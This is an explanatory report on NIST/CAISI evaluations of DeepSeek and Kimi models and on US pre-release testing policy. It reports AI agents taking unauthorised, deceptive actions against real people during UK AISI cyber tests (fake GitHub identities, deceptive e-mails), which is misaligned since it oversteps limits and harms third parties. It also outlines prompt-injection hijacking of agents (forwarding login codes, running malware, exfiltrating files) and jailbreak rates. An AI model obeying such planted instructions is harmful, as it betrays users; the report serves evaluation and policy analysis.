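CAISI's hijacking test used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, according to Tom's Hardware. AgentDojo simulates four settings: an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each, an AI agent uses software tools to do an ordinary job for a user, but an attacker has planted instructions for a harmful job in material the agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise the week's e-mails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a login code to a stranger. Evaluators count the agent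 as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's job, and the score is the percentage of attacks that succeed.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI first published in January 2025, describes how CAISI extended the framework. Its staff fixed errors in the existing scenarios and added more serious attacks. One was meant to make the agent download a program from an untrusted address and run it on a simulated version of the user's computer. Another was meant to make the agent send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown person. A third was meant to make it e-mail everyone the user was due to meet, with a link that supposedly led to meeting notes.

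Agents based on R1-0528, which NIST called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

Twelve times a tiny risk may still be small, so users also need to know how often attacks succeed. Ticong gave rates for one type of attack, the theft of one-time login codes. The original R1 tried to send these codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, which is far too often for a company that wants an agent to read its e-mail. The rate for American models was 4%.

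The earlier AgentDojo work is a reason for caution about the American scores as well. In January 2025 the office had tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff then worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to devise attacks especially for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and trying them on others. The new attacks raised the success rate to 81%. On a set of five harmful jobs, giving the attacker 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

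A low score means that a model resists the attacks in the test, though a determined attacker may find others that work. The large difference between DeepSeek and the American models is still useful to know, particularly since most criminals start with existing methods. But the factor of 12 applies only to the attacks that CAISI chose, and it could well shrink if someone designed attacks for each American model separately.

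### How CAISI tested for jailbreaks

In the simpler jailbreak test, CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking technique, and counted how many they answered. R1-0528 answered 94%, and the American reference models answered 8%. Ticong reported that DeepSeek answered 95 to 100% of requests, including ones for steps to make malware, and that American models answered 5 to 12%. Her range for DeepSeek starts just above NIST's figure for R1-0528, and NIST's own number is the one to use.

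The test measured only willingness to answer, so officials also need the cybersecurity benchmarks to judge the danger. V3.1 was well behind GPT-5 on those benchmarks. These results suggest that DeepSeek's models were more willing to help an attacker but less able to do so.

The jailbreak score matters most to a company that offers the model to the public, for example as a customer-service chatbot, and wants to prevent misuse. The company can add its own filters and, because the weights are open, retrain the model. Ticong mentioned that Huawei and Zhejiang University had made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei said blocks nearly all common threats. The score matters much less when someone downloads the weights to do harm, since they can remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss.

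### How CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives

CAISI had to build its own test of political content because no standard one existed. It wrote a set of politically sensitive questions and, for each, listed Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that a model might repeat in reply. A model's score on a question is the percentage of the listed talking points that its answer endorses, so endorsing one of four scores 25%. CAISI then averages the scores across all the questions.

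NIST highlighted its finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did, though the rates were fairly low. On one set of questions, according to Ticong, V3.1 went along with 5% of the misleading talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

CAISI enlarged the set of questions and talking points before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. It also added tests in Spanish and Arabic. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, Kimi was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but English tests alone would have suggested that it was nearly uncensored.

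Independent findings support the result on R1-0528. The non-profit SpeechMap.ai had found it the most strictly controlled DeepSeek model to date, according to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). The China Media Project observed that the model tended to answer sensitive questions about China with stock phrases like those in state media.

The gap between languages is harder to interpret. A developer may have trained the model to follow the official line in Chinese, but a model that learns from Chinese text will also absorb a great deal of state media without anyone intending it. A Fortune article by Osmonbekov (2026) later reported that researchers had found a similar gap in American models, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus giving answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* also found evidence that Chinese state media enters training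 data and affects what models say about China. The best way to isolate deliberate censorship is therefore to compare a Chinese model with an American one in the same language, which CAISI did by including GPT-5 in its test.

The score also seems to miss censorship by refusal. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre endorses no talking point, so it could get a low score under CAISI's definition, though most users would call it censored. CAISI blurs this distinction by calling the results both a "CCP alignment score" and a measure of censorship.

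### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. The agency judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. In hacking and software engineering, Kimi was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were no longer the newest American models.

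"Modest" fairly describes most of the scores in the table. Kimi scored about a point higher than V3.1 in software and general knowledge and no higher on Cybench. But it scored about seven points higher on each mathematics contest and 14 points higher on CVE-Bench, and its 93.1 on SMT 2025 beat GPT-5's score. Kimi beat gpt-oss on every benchmark except Cybench, and CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the frontier for open-weight models.

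CAISI took Kimi as a sign of growing depth in the Chinese industry, because a second company had now produced a leading Chinese model. Officials who followed only DeepSeek would have missed it, and a law aimed only at DeepSeek would not have applied to Kimi.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi was much narrower than its September evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI published results on capability, political content and downloads, but none on hijacking or jailbreaks. A company that wanted to use Kimi as an agent therefore could not tell from the evaluation whether Kimi resisted attacks any better than DeepSeek's models.

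### What download counts can show

Both evaluations used downloads as a measure of adoption. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A month after Kimi's release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only 10% as often as R1 at the same point, and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss.

Kimi had a tenth of R1's downloads and under a twentieth of gpt-oss's, which implies that gpt-oss, the American open model, had at least roughly twice as many as R1 in its first month. CAISI did not point this out. R1 had a far greater effect on politicians, despite having fewer downloads.

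Download counts are public and easy to collect, and officials can use them to compare early interest in two models on the same site. But they are a poor guide to how much people use a model. A cloud company may download the weights once and serve a million customers. A software team can also add hundreds of downloads without adding any users if its test system fetches a fresh copy every night. Hugging Face's figures don't include copies that people share privately or get from another site, or people who use DeepSeek's app or API, since they never download the weights. Very large models may also get fewer downloads because many people who admire them don't have the expensive hardware needed to run them.

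Other measures can rank the models differently. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. Queries reflect actual use more closely than downloads do, but OpenRouter serves only part of the market, and its figures leave out everyone who runs the model privately.

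These counts don't show officials who is using a model or what for. A hospital that processes patient records with V3.1 and a student who tries it once and deletes it would each count as one download. A year later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track.

### Objections to the DeepSeek evaluation

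Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford has an interest in the matter because he makes "uncensored" open models, but several of his criticisms deserve an answer.

He complained that CAISI had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights at home, which sends nothing. He suggested that readers run the model while monitoring their network connection. He is right about the flow of data to DeepSeek, and that NIST reported no backdoor or spyware in the weights. But his test would not reveal the hijacking problem. An agent needs access to e-mail or the internet to be useful, and if it follows instructions hidden in a message, it can send the user's files to a criminal from the user's own computer, without DeepSeek's involvement. Monitoring the network would also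 not reveal that a model had been trained to write subtly insecure code.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's models. He said it would have found them easy to jailbreak too, because open models generally have fewer safeguards. CAISI did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but part of his objection still holds because NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American models. Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". If gpt-oss was one of four models behind the 8% average, it can't have answered more than 32% of the requests, which is far below DeepSeek's 94%. Separate figures in the summary would have shown readers how much of the gap was between Chinese and American models and how much was between open and closed ones.

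Hartford called the private benchmarks advocacy because outsiders can't reproduce the results. Keeping some tests private guards against models trained on the questions, but it also means outsiders have to trust an agency whose department has a stake in the outcome. Anyone can rerun public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified on V3.1, however, and the gaps in software and hacking also appear on public tests.

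That stake was plain from the announcement, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department runs the tests and also promotes American exports. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", comparing it to the spread of the Chinese telecoms company's equipment.

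Hartford concluded that the evaluation was industrial policy presented as security research. The motive does not make the measurements wrong, and the hijacking result in particular would matter to a buyer in any country. The motive more likely affected which results NIST put first. Readers of the summary learned that DeepSeek trailed the best American models, but only the December table showed that V3.1 beat the American open-weight model on most general tests. The researchers seem to have been more careful than the Secretary. They described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

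DeepSeek released an experimental version of its next model, V3.2, in the same week as the evaluation, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this might make some of the results moot. The company's models were already improving quickly. In the published scores, R1 solved 25.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and V3.1, released later the same year, solved 54.8%. Because CAISI had compared the models at only one point in time, officials could see that DeepSeek was behind, but not by how many months or whether it was catching up.

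## Spring 2026: measuring how many months Chinese models are behind

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, on 23 April 2026, and CAISI then published its first estimate of the lag in months. V4 came in a large version, V4 Pro, and a smaller one, V4 Flash. DeepSeek chose the permissive MIT licence while other Chinese developers were moving away from open releases, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. Anyone can download V4 Pro, but few people own hardware that can run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

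CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 1 May. It judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own scores, as CAISI read them, put V4 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The difference matters for the kind of early warning NTIA had proposed in 2024, because if an American closed model gains a dangerous ability, officials might have eight months or only two before anyone can download a model that matches it.

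This evaluation covered capability and cost. CAISI published nothing in May on whether V4 resists hijacking or jailbreaks, or on its political content.

### The scores

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, several of them new since 2025. CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult hacking exercises from a platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. FrontierScience, from OpenAI, contains olympiad problems and research-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

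Two of the nine benchmarks were held out: PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and the "semi-private" portion of ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall score for each model in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
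| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
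| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek had published a more flattering comparison in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to the report, V4 solved 80.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and had a programming contest rating of 3206, slightly above GPT-5.4's 3168. But the report also showed V4 well behind on Apex, a very hard mathematics set, where it scored 38.3%, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

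DeepSeek concluded that V4's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In its internal tests of agents, V4 approached the level of Opus 4.5, then five months old. CAISI's comparison left out DeepSeek's admission that V4 was behind. The two organisations' estimates therefore differed by roughly two to five months, rather than the six that CAISI's summary implies.

CAISI illustrated the disagreement with a chart of benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported and on which V4 lagged. But DeepSeek also hadn't reported FrontierScience or the three mathematics contests, and V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all four. V4's weakness seems to have depended more on the kind of task than on who ran the test.

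### Putting 35 models on one scale

To convert these percentages into a number of months, CAISI needed a single measure of capability for both old and new models. Its chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but CAISI had tested different models on different benchmarks, so a simple average would not work.

CAISI compares models using item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that can also compare students who took different exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be better than one who gets 80% on an easy one. If enough other students have answered questions from both exams, examiners can use their answers to work out how much harder the first one was and adjust for it. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Evaluators increasingly use IRT to estimate what AI models can do and to rank them, according to *Can We Trust Item Response Theory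 for AI Evaluation?* (2026).

In CAISI's version, each model has an unknown capability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty, and zero as capability falls below it. CAISI then found the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks wouldn't dominate one with thirty.

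The scores are easiest to interpret as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under the formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10.

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, which multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so it should solve the same task about 76% of the time.

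The same lead produces a smaller difference in percentage points on tasks that are very easy or very hard. GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, and 61% of the time on tasks where V4 succeeds 10% of the time. On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two kinds of task, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 80%. The results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are much like this. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, a far smaller gap than expected from a 460-point lead.

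### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws a straight trend line for each country. It fits the lines only to frontier models, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as models more capable than any earlier model by developers from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason before answering.

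CAISI measures the lag as the time between V4's release and the date when American models had reached the same level on the chart. The matching American model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. CAISI also found that the American frontier as a whole tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated lag depends on V4's score. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, eight and a half months after GPT-5, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American models gained 460 points in that time, or about 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 is 28 points either way, only about two weeks of progress at that rate. But that margin doesn't account for CAISI possibly choosing the wrong benchmarks. V4 would have needed about 935 points to be six months behind, the upper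 end of DeepSeek's own estimate, and a different set of tests could plausibly make that much difference.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Digital Today put V4 about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026. Comparing the two countries' best models the day before V4's release would have shown a longer lag, even though neither country's rate of progress had changed. Fitting straight lines smooths out such jumps, but each line depends on fairly few record-setting models.

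CAISI's published results don't include Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which may have been more capable than V4. K2.6 was released three days before V4, and Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, gave it a score of 54 on the company's own index, compared with 52 for V4. CAISI was careful to call V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. If K2.6 would also have beaten V4 on CAISI's benchmarks, the Chinese trend line was a little too low.

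### What a single score leaves out

V4 scored 97% on OTIS-AIME, a mathematics contest, and 44% on PortBench, which put it three and 34 points behind GPT-5.5 respectively. These gaps are more informative than the raw scores because the tests differ in difficulty. V4 had almost caught up with the best American model in mathematics, but in hacking it did no better than GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's small, cheap models.

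CAISI's formula cannot represent such a profile because it gives each model only one θ. Two models that attempt the same tasks and solve the same weighted number of them get the same θ, even if one excels at mathematics and fails at hacking while the other is mediocre at both. The formula also implies that a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, so if V4 solved each FrontierScience problem 74% of the time, Opus should have solved about 90% of them, but it scored 72%. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which would shrink the expected lead but not reverse it. Some of this is noise, but V4 also beat Opus on all three mathematics contests, and "eight months behind" describes those results poorly.

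Mathematics had little effect on the gap between the leading models because its benchmarks had become too easy. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME, so its score doesn't show how much better it is than a model that can only just do the same. In IRT, the information a task provides about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time, so one of the harder tasks provides as much information as eight or nine of the easier ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also used IRT in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, and found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult ones.

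The gap therefore comes mostly from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, as Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. If CAISI's weights apply to the nine benchmarks in the table, these three would make up half the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cyber benchmark, and ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, would each count for a fifth, and PortBench for a tenth. Each mathematics contest would count for a fifteenth.

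Simple averages are cruder than IRT, but they show roughly how much the choice of domains matters. Across the five domains, Opus 4.6 averaged 70.7% and V4 63.1%, a gap of about 7.6 points. Without abstract reasoning the gap is 5.3 points, and without cyber as well it is 2.4. A critic could fairly say that CAISI's choice of domains made V4 look bad. But cyber is the domain that worries security officials most, so an index without it would be less useful to them.

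The comparison with GPT-5 depends on the same few tests. GPT-5 isn't in the table of results for V4, but CAISI had tested it on four of the same benchmarks for its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. V4 beat GPT-5's earlier scores on all four: 74% against 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% against 92% on SMT. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, but if V4 was level with GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse on other benchmarks, presumably the newer and harder ones.

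Officials would learn more from a separate lag for each domain, because NTIA's idea of a runway applies to particular dangers. For example, a lag for cyber alone, which UK AISI later estimated, is a better guide to how long they have to prepare for improved hacking tools than an average that includes competition mathematics.

### Tests that outsiders cannot run

The PortBench result is the easiest to doubt, because neither DeepSeek nor anyone else can check the 44% figure. Hartford made the same complaint about CAISI's private benchmarks in 2025.

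CAISI's main defence is that public benchmarks can be contaminated, because a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them online during the test. SWE-bench Verified tests models on repairs that programmers have already made, and when CAISI gave agents internet access, it found them looking up the repaired code. Agents cannot do this on PortBench because its answers are not public.

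A model can also get good at a public benchmark by practising similar tasks. Before CAISI's evaluation came out, Lambert (2026) suspected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He wrote that leading American developers pay very high prices for new training environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise, and that the developers following them later buy the same environments at a steep discount. Chinese models can therefore keep up on whatever the popular indexes measure while doing much worse on unusual tests such as ARC-AGI-2. Lambert thought it would be naive to attribute their success to this alone, and called the models strong.

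V4's results fit his description. If he is right, the skill is real but narrower than it appears from the public scores, and private tests are a good way to measure how narrow it is.

Private tests may also be biased, however. CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. To test closed American models, CAISI has to send the questions to the companies' own services or to cloud providers. Unless those companies discard the questions, they gradually collect test material that DeepSeek doesn't have. There is no sign that this affected the results, but CAISI could guard against it by replacing the tasks regularly.

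CAISI's other defence is that it committed to the set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out the crudest form of bias, which would be running thirty benchmarks and reporting the nine that suited American models. It doesn't rule out choosing tests that Chinese models were likely to fail, since someone designing a set of tests in early 2026 could have predicted roughly which ones those were. V4's weakness on ARC-AGI-2, for example, was no surprise, because Lambert had named it as a weak point of open models eleven days earlier.

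CAISI has also changed its set of benchmarks between evaluations. When it assessed another Chinese model in July, the set no longer included ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. A change in the reported lag between May and July could therefore come partly from the change of tests.

The complaint about secrecy applies to only part of the evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, controls ARC-AGI-2. CAISI describes its hacking exercises as public, and V4 also scored far below GPT-5.5 on those, 32% to 71%. That result has a different weakness, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the exercises and used IRT to estimate its score on the whole set. This is a legitimate use of the method, but it assumes that a single θ describes V4's ability, which the rest of the table gives reason to doubt.

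In May, CAISI promised to publish a full account of its method soon, which could have answered several of these points. By early December, NIST's list of CAISI news showed no separate paper on the method, though the July assessment had added the definition of a frontier model and details of the trend lines.

### Whether the test brought out what V4 can do

A model's score on an agent task depends partly on the harness, the software that passes files to the model, runs its commands and returns the results. CAISI used the same simple agent for every model and gave each a fixed budget of weighted tokens. Output tokens counted in full, distinct input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, which include text the model reads again, at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones, but takes in 10 million altogether because it rereads its notes at every step. It uses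 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed for a SWE-bench Verified task.

Brand and Lambert objected that nobody uses models in such simple set-ups. Developers train them to work in much better harnesses, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They wrote that benchmarks with simple set-ups suggest AI cannot yet translate an application into another programming language, yet Bun, a widely used programming tool, had just moved from Zig to Rust with a million lines of changes. They wanted evaluators to test each model in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for that model.

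This is a good argument that CAISI underestimates models in general. It is less clear that CAISI exaggerates the gap, since better harnesses would also help American models. GPT-5.5 reached 78% on PortBench with CAISI's simple agent. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones in practice, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

One small piece of evidence suggests that the set-up hurt V4 in particular. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's score for Opus 4.6 was about two points lower than the one in *DeepSeek-V4*, but its score for V4 was almost seven points lower. DeepSeek had tested V4 in its own harness, with up to 500 steps per task, which presumably suited the model. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent and token budgets.

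To check that it was running V4 correctly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result of 90% on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so this check can't show whether the agent or the budget lowered V4's scores on PortBench or the hacking exercises.

### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI also uses IRT to combine many benchmarks into an index. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Using the same index, Brand and Lambert put the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1.

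The four-month figure is puzzling because Epoch gives the average gap in 2026 as 8 points on its scale and compares that to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Even if evaluators agree on the scores, their estimates of the gap evidently depend a good deal on how they convert points into months. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2) both fall inside that range, so this index alone cannot establish whether K2.6 was eight months behind or level.

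The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the separate question of whether the gap is growing. The lines on CAISI's chart move apart over time, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap between the two countries. The Decoder suspected CAISI of having a political agenda. CAISI's text was more cautious than its chart, describing a lead of roughly eight months without claiming that it was growing.

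People with no stake in CAISI's method also thought V4 was well behind American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found DeepSeek's admission that V4 was three to six months behind broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead, and added that the gap might be widening. ChinaTalk's writers thought V4 was further behind than DeepSeek admitted. CAISI's figure is high compared with other published estimates for early 2026, but not far from them. The claim that V4 equalled two-month-old American models has much less support, and DeepSeek never made it in those words.

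### The cost comparison

In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance. This time CAISI found that V4 was cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability, and listed this among its key findings. This counts against the suspicion that CAISI reports only what favours American companies.

To choose an American model for the comparison, CAISI excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its overall score, 749, is close to V4's 800. CAISI then used the developers' list prices per million tokens to calculate how much each model cost to run on the tasks that both had solved.

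| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input already in the cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A cache stores text the model has already processed, so that rereading it costs less. V4 costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for new input but less for cached input and output, so which model is cheaper depends on the job. If both models use the same number of tokens, an agent task that involves reading 100,000 new tokens, rereading 2 million from the cache and writing 50,000 costs about 38 cents with V4 and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarising a 100,000-token document in 2,000 tokens costs 18 cents with V4 and about 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

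In CAISI's tests, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI excluded PortBench from the cost comparison because its cost method can't yet handle partial-credit scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. Both reasons are plausible, but these were the only held-out benchmarks, so the cost finding is based only on public ones.

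Comparing costs only on tasks that both models solved keeps a model from looking cheap because it stopped early. But it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which a customer would still have to pay for. On the hacking exercises, both models failed about two-thirds of the time.

GPT-5.4 mini is also the right comparison only for buyers who need no more ability than V4 has. V4's price doesn't help those whose work requires GPT-5.5. The Decoder expected many businesses to settle for a cheap model that was good enough, citing Cursor, an American coding tool whose makers had built their own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

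## Mid-2026: government access to American models before release

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled, which it can't do with closed-weight models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. After a closed-weight model is released, CAISI can query it through an API, but it gets the same refusals as any other customer, and criminals can already use the model by then. To test a closed-weight model before release, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation.

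### The testing agreements

The office announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although NIST's announcement did not mention Meta.

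The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do research with the developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. CAISI has published assessments of only a few models, so most of the results evidently stayed inside the government.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or none. If an ordinary version refuses to break into a test server, evaluators can't tell whether it is able to, and a user who jailbreaks the model might find out first. A version that doesn't refuse lets them measure the ability directly. NIST added that evaluators from other agencies may take part and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

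Such tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and without some of the usual filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. For example, they created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive e-mails to maintainers of real software.

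### Mythos Preview and the change of policy

The Trump administration began by removing federal requirements on AI developers, including those in the 2023 order. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, seems to have changed the administration's view in spring 2026. The day before NIST announced the new agreements, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. SecureWorld, citing that report, described Mythos as the catalyst.

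In 2024, NTIA found the evidence on cyberattacks unclear, partly because criminals already had free hacking tools. But those tools mostly exploit known flaws. A model that finds new ones could give an unskilled attacker an ability that previously took years to acquire, and could also let defenders repair the same flaws first. It therefore matters a great deal who gets the model first and how long they have it before others do.

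In late May the administration abruptly postponed signing an AI executive order, after inviting leading AI executives to the event. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the postponed draft "nearly identical" to the final one. Both accounts could be right if there were more than two drafts.

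### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified cyber benchmarks and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to such models.

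The Director of the NSA decides which models are covered, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA Director may also consult others in the Department of War (the Pentagon). The order gives the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, a consulting role in designing the benchmarks and the framework, but does not list either official among those the NSA consults about a particular model. It also does not mention CAISI, which NIST had described four weeks earlier as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing.

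The threshold in the order depends only on cyber ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. The threshold is also secret, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Under the 2023 order, a company could tell whether it had to report by counting its training operations. Now it has to ask, so the framework must include a way for developers to find out whether a model still under development qualifies. Outsiders have to trust the testers to set a sensible threshold and apply it equally to all companies, just as they have to trust them on CAISI's private benchmarks.

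Under the order, government access can begin up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it before the public. Press accounts usually describe the period as up to 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

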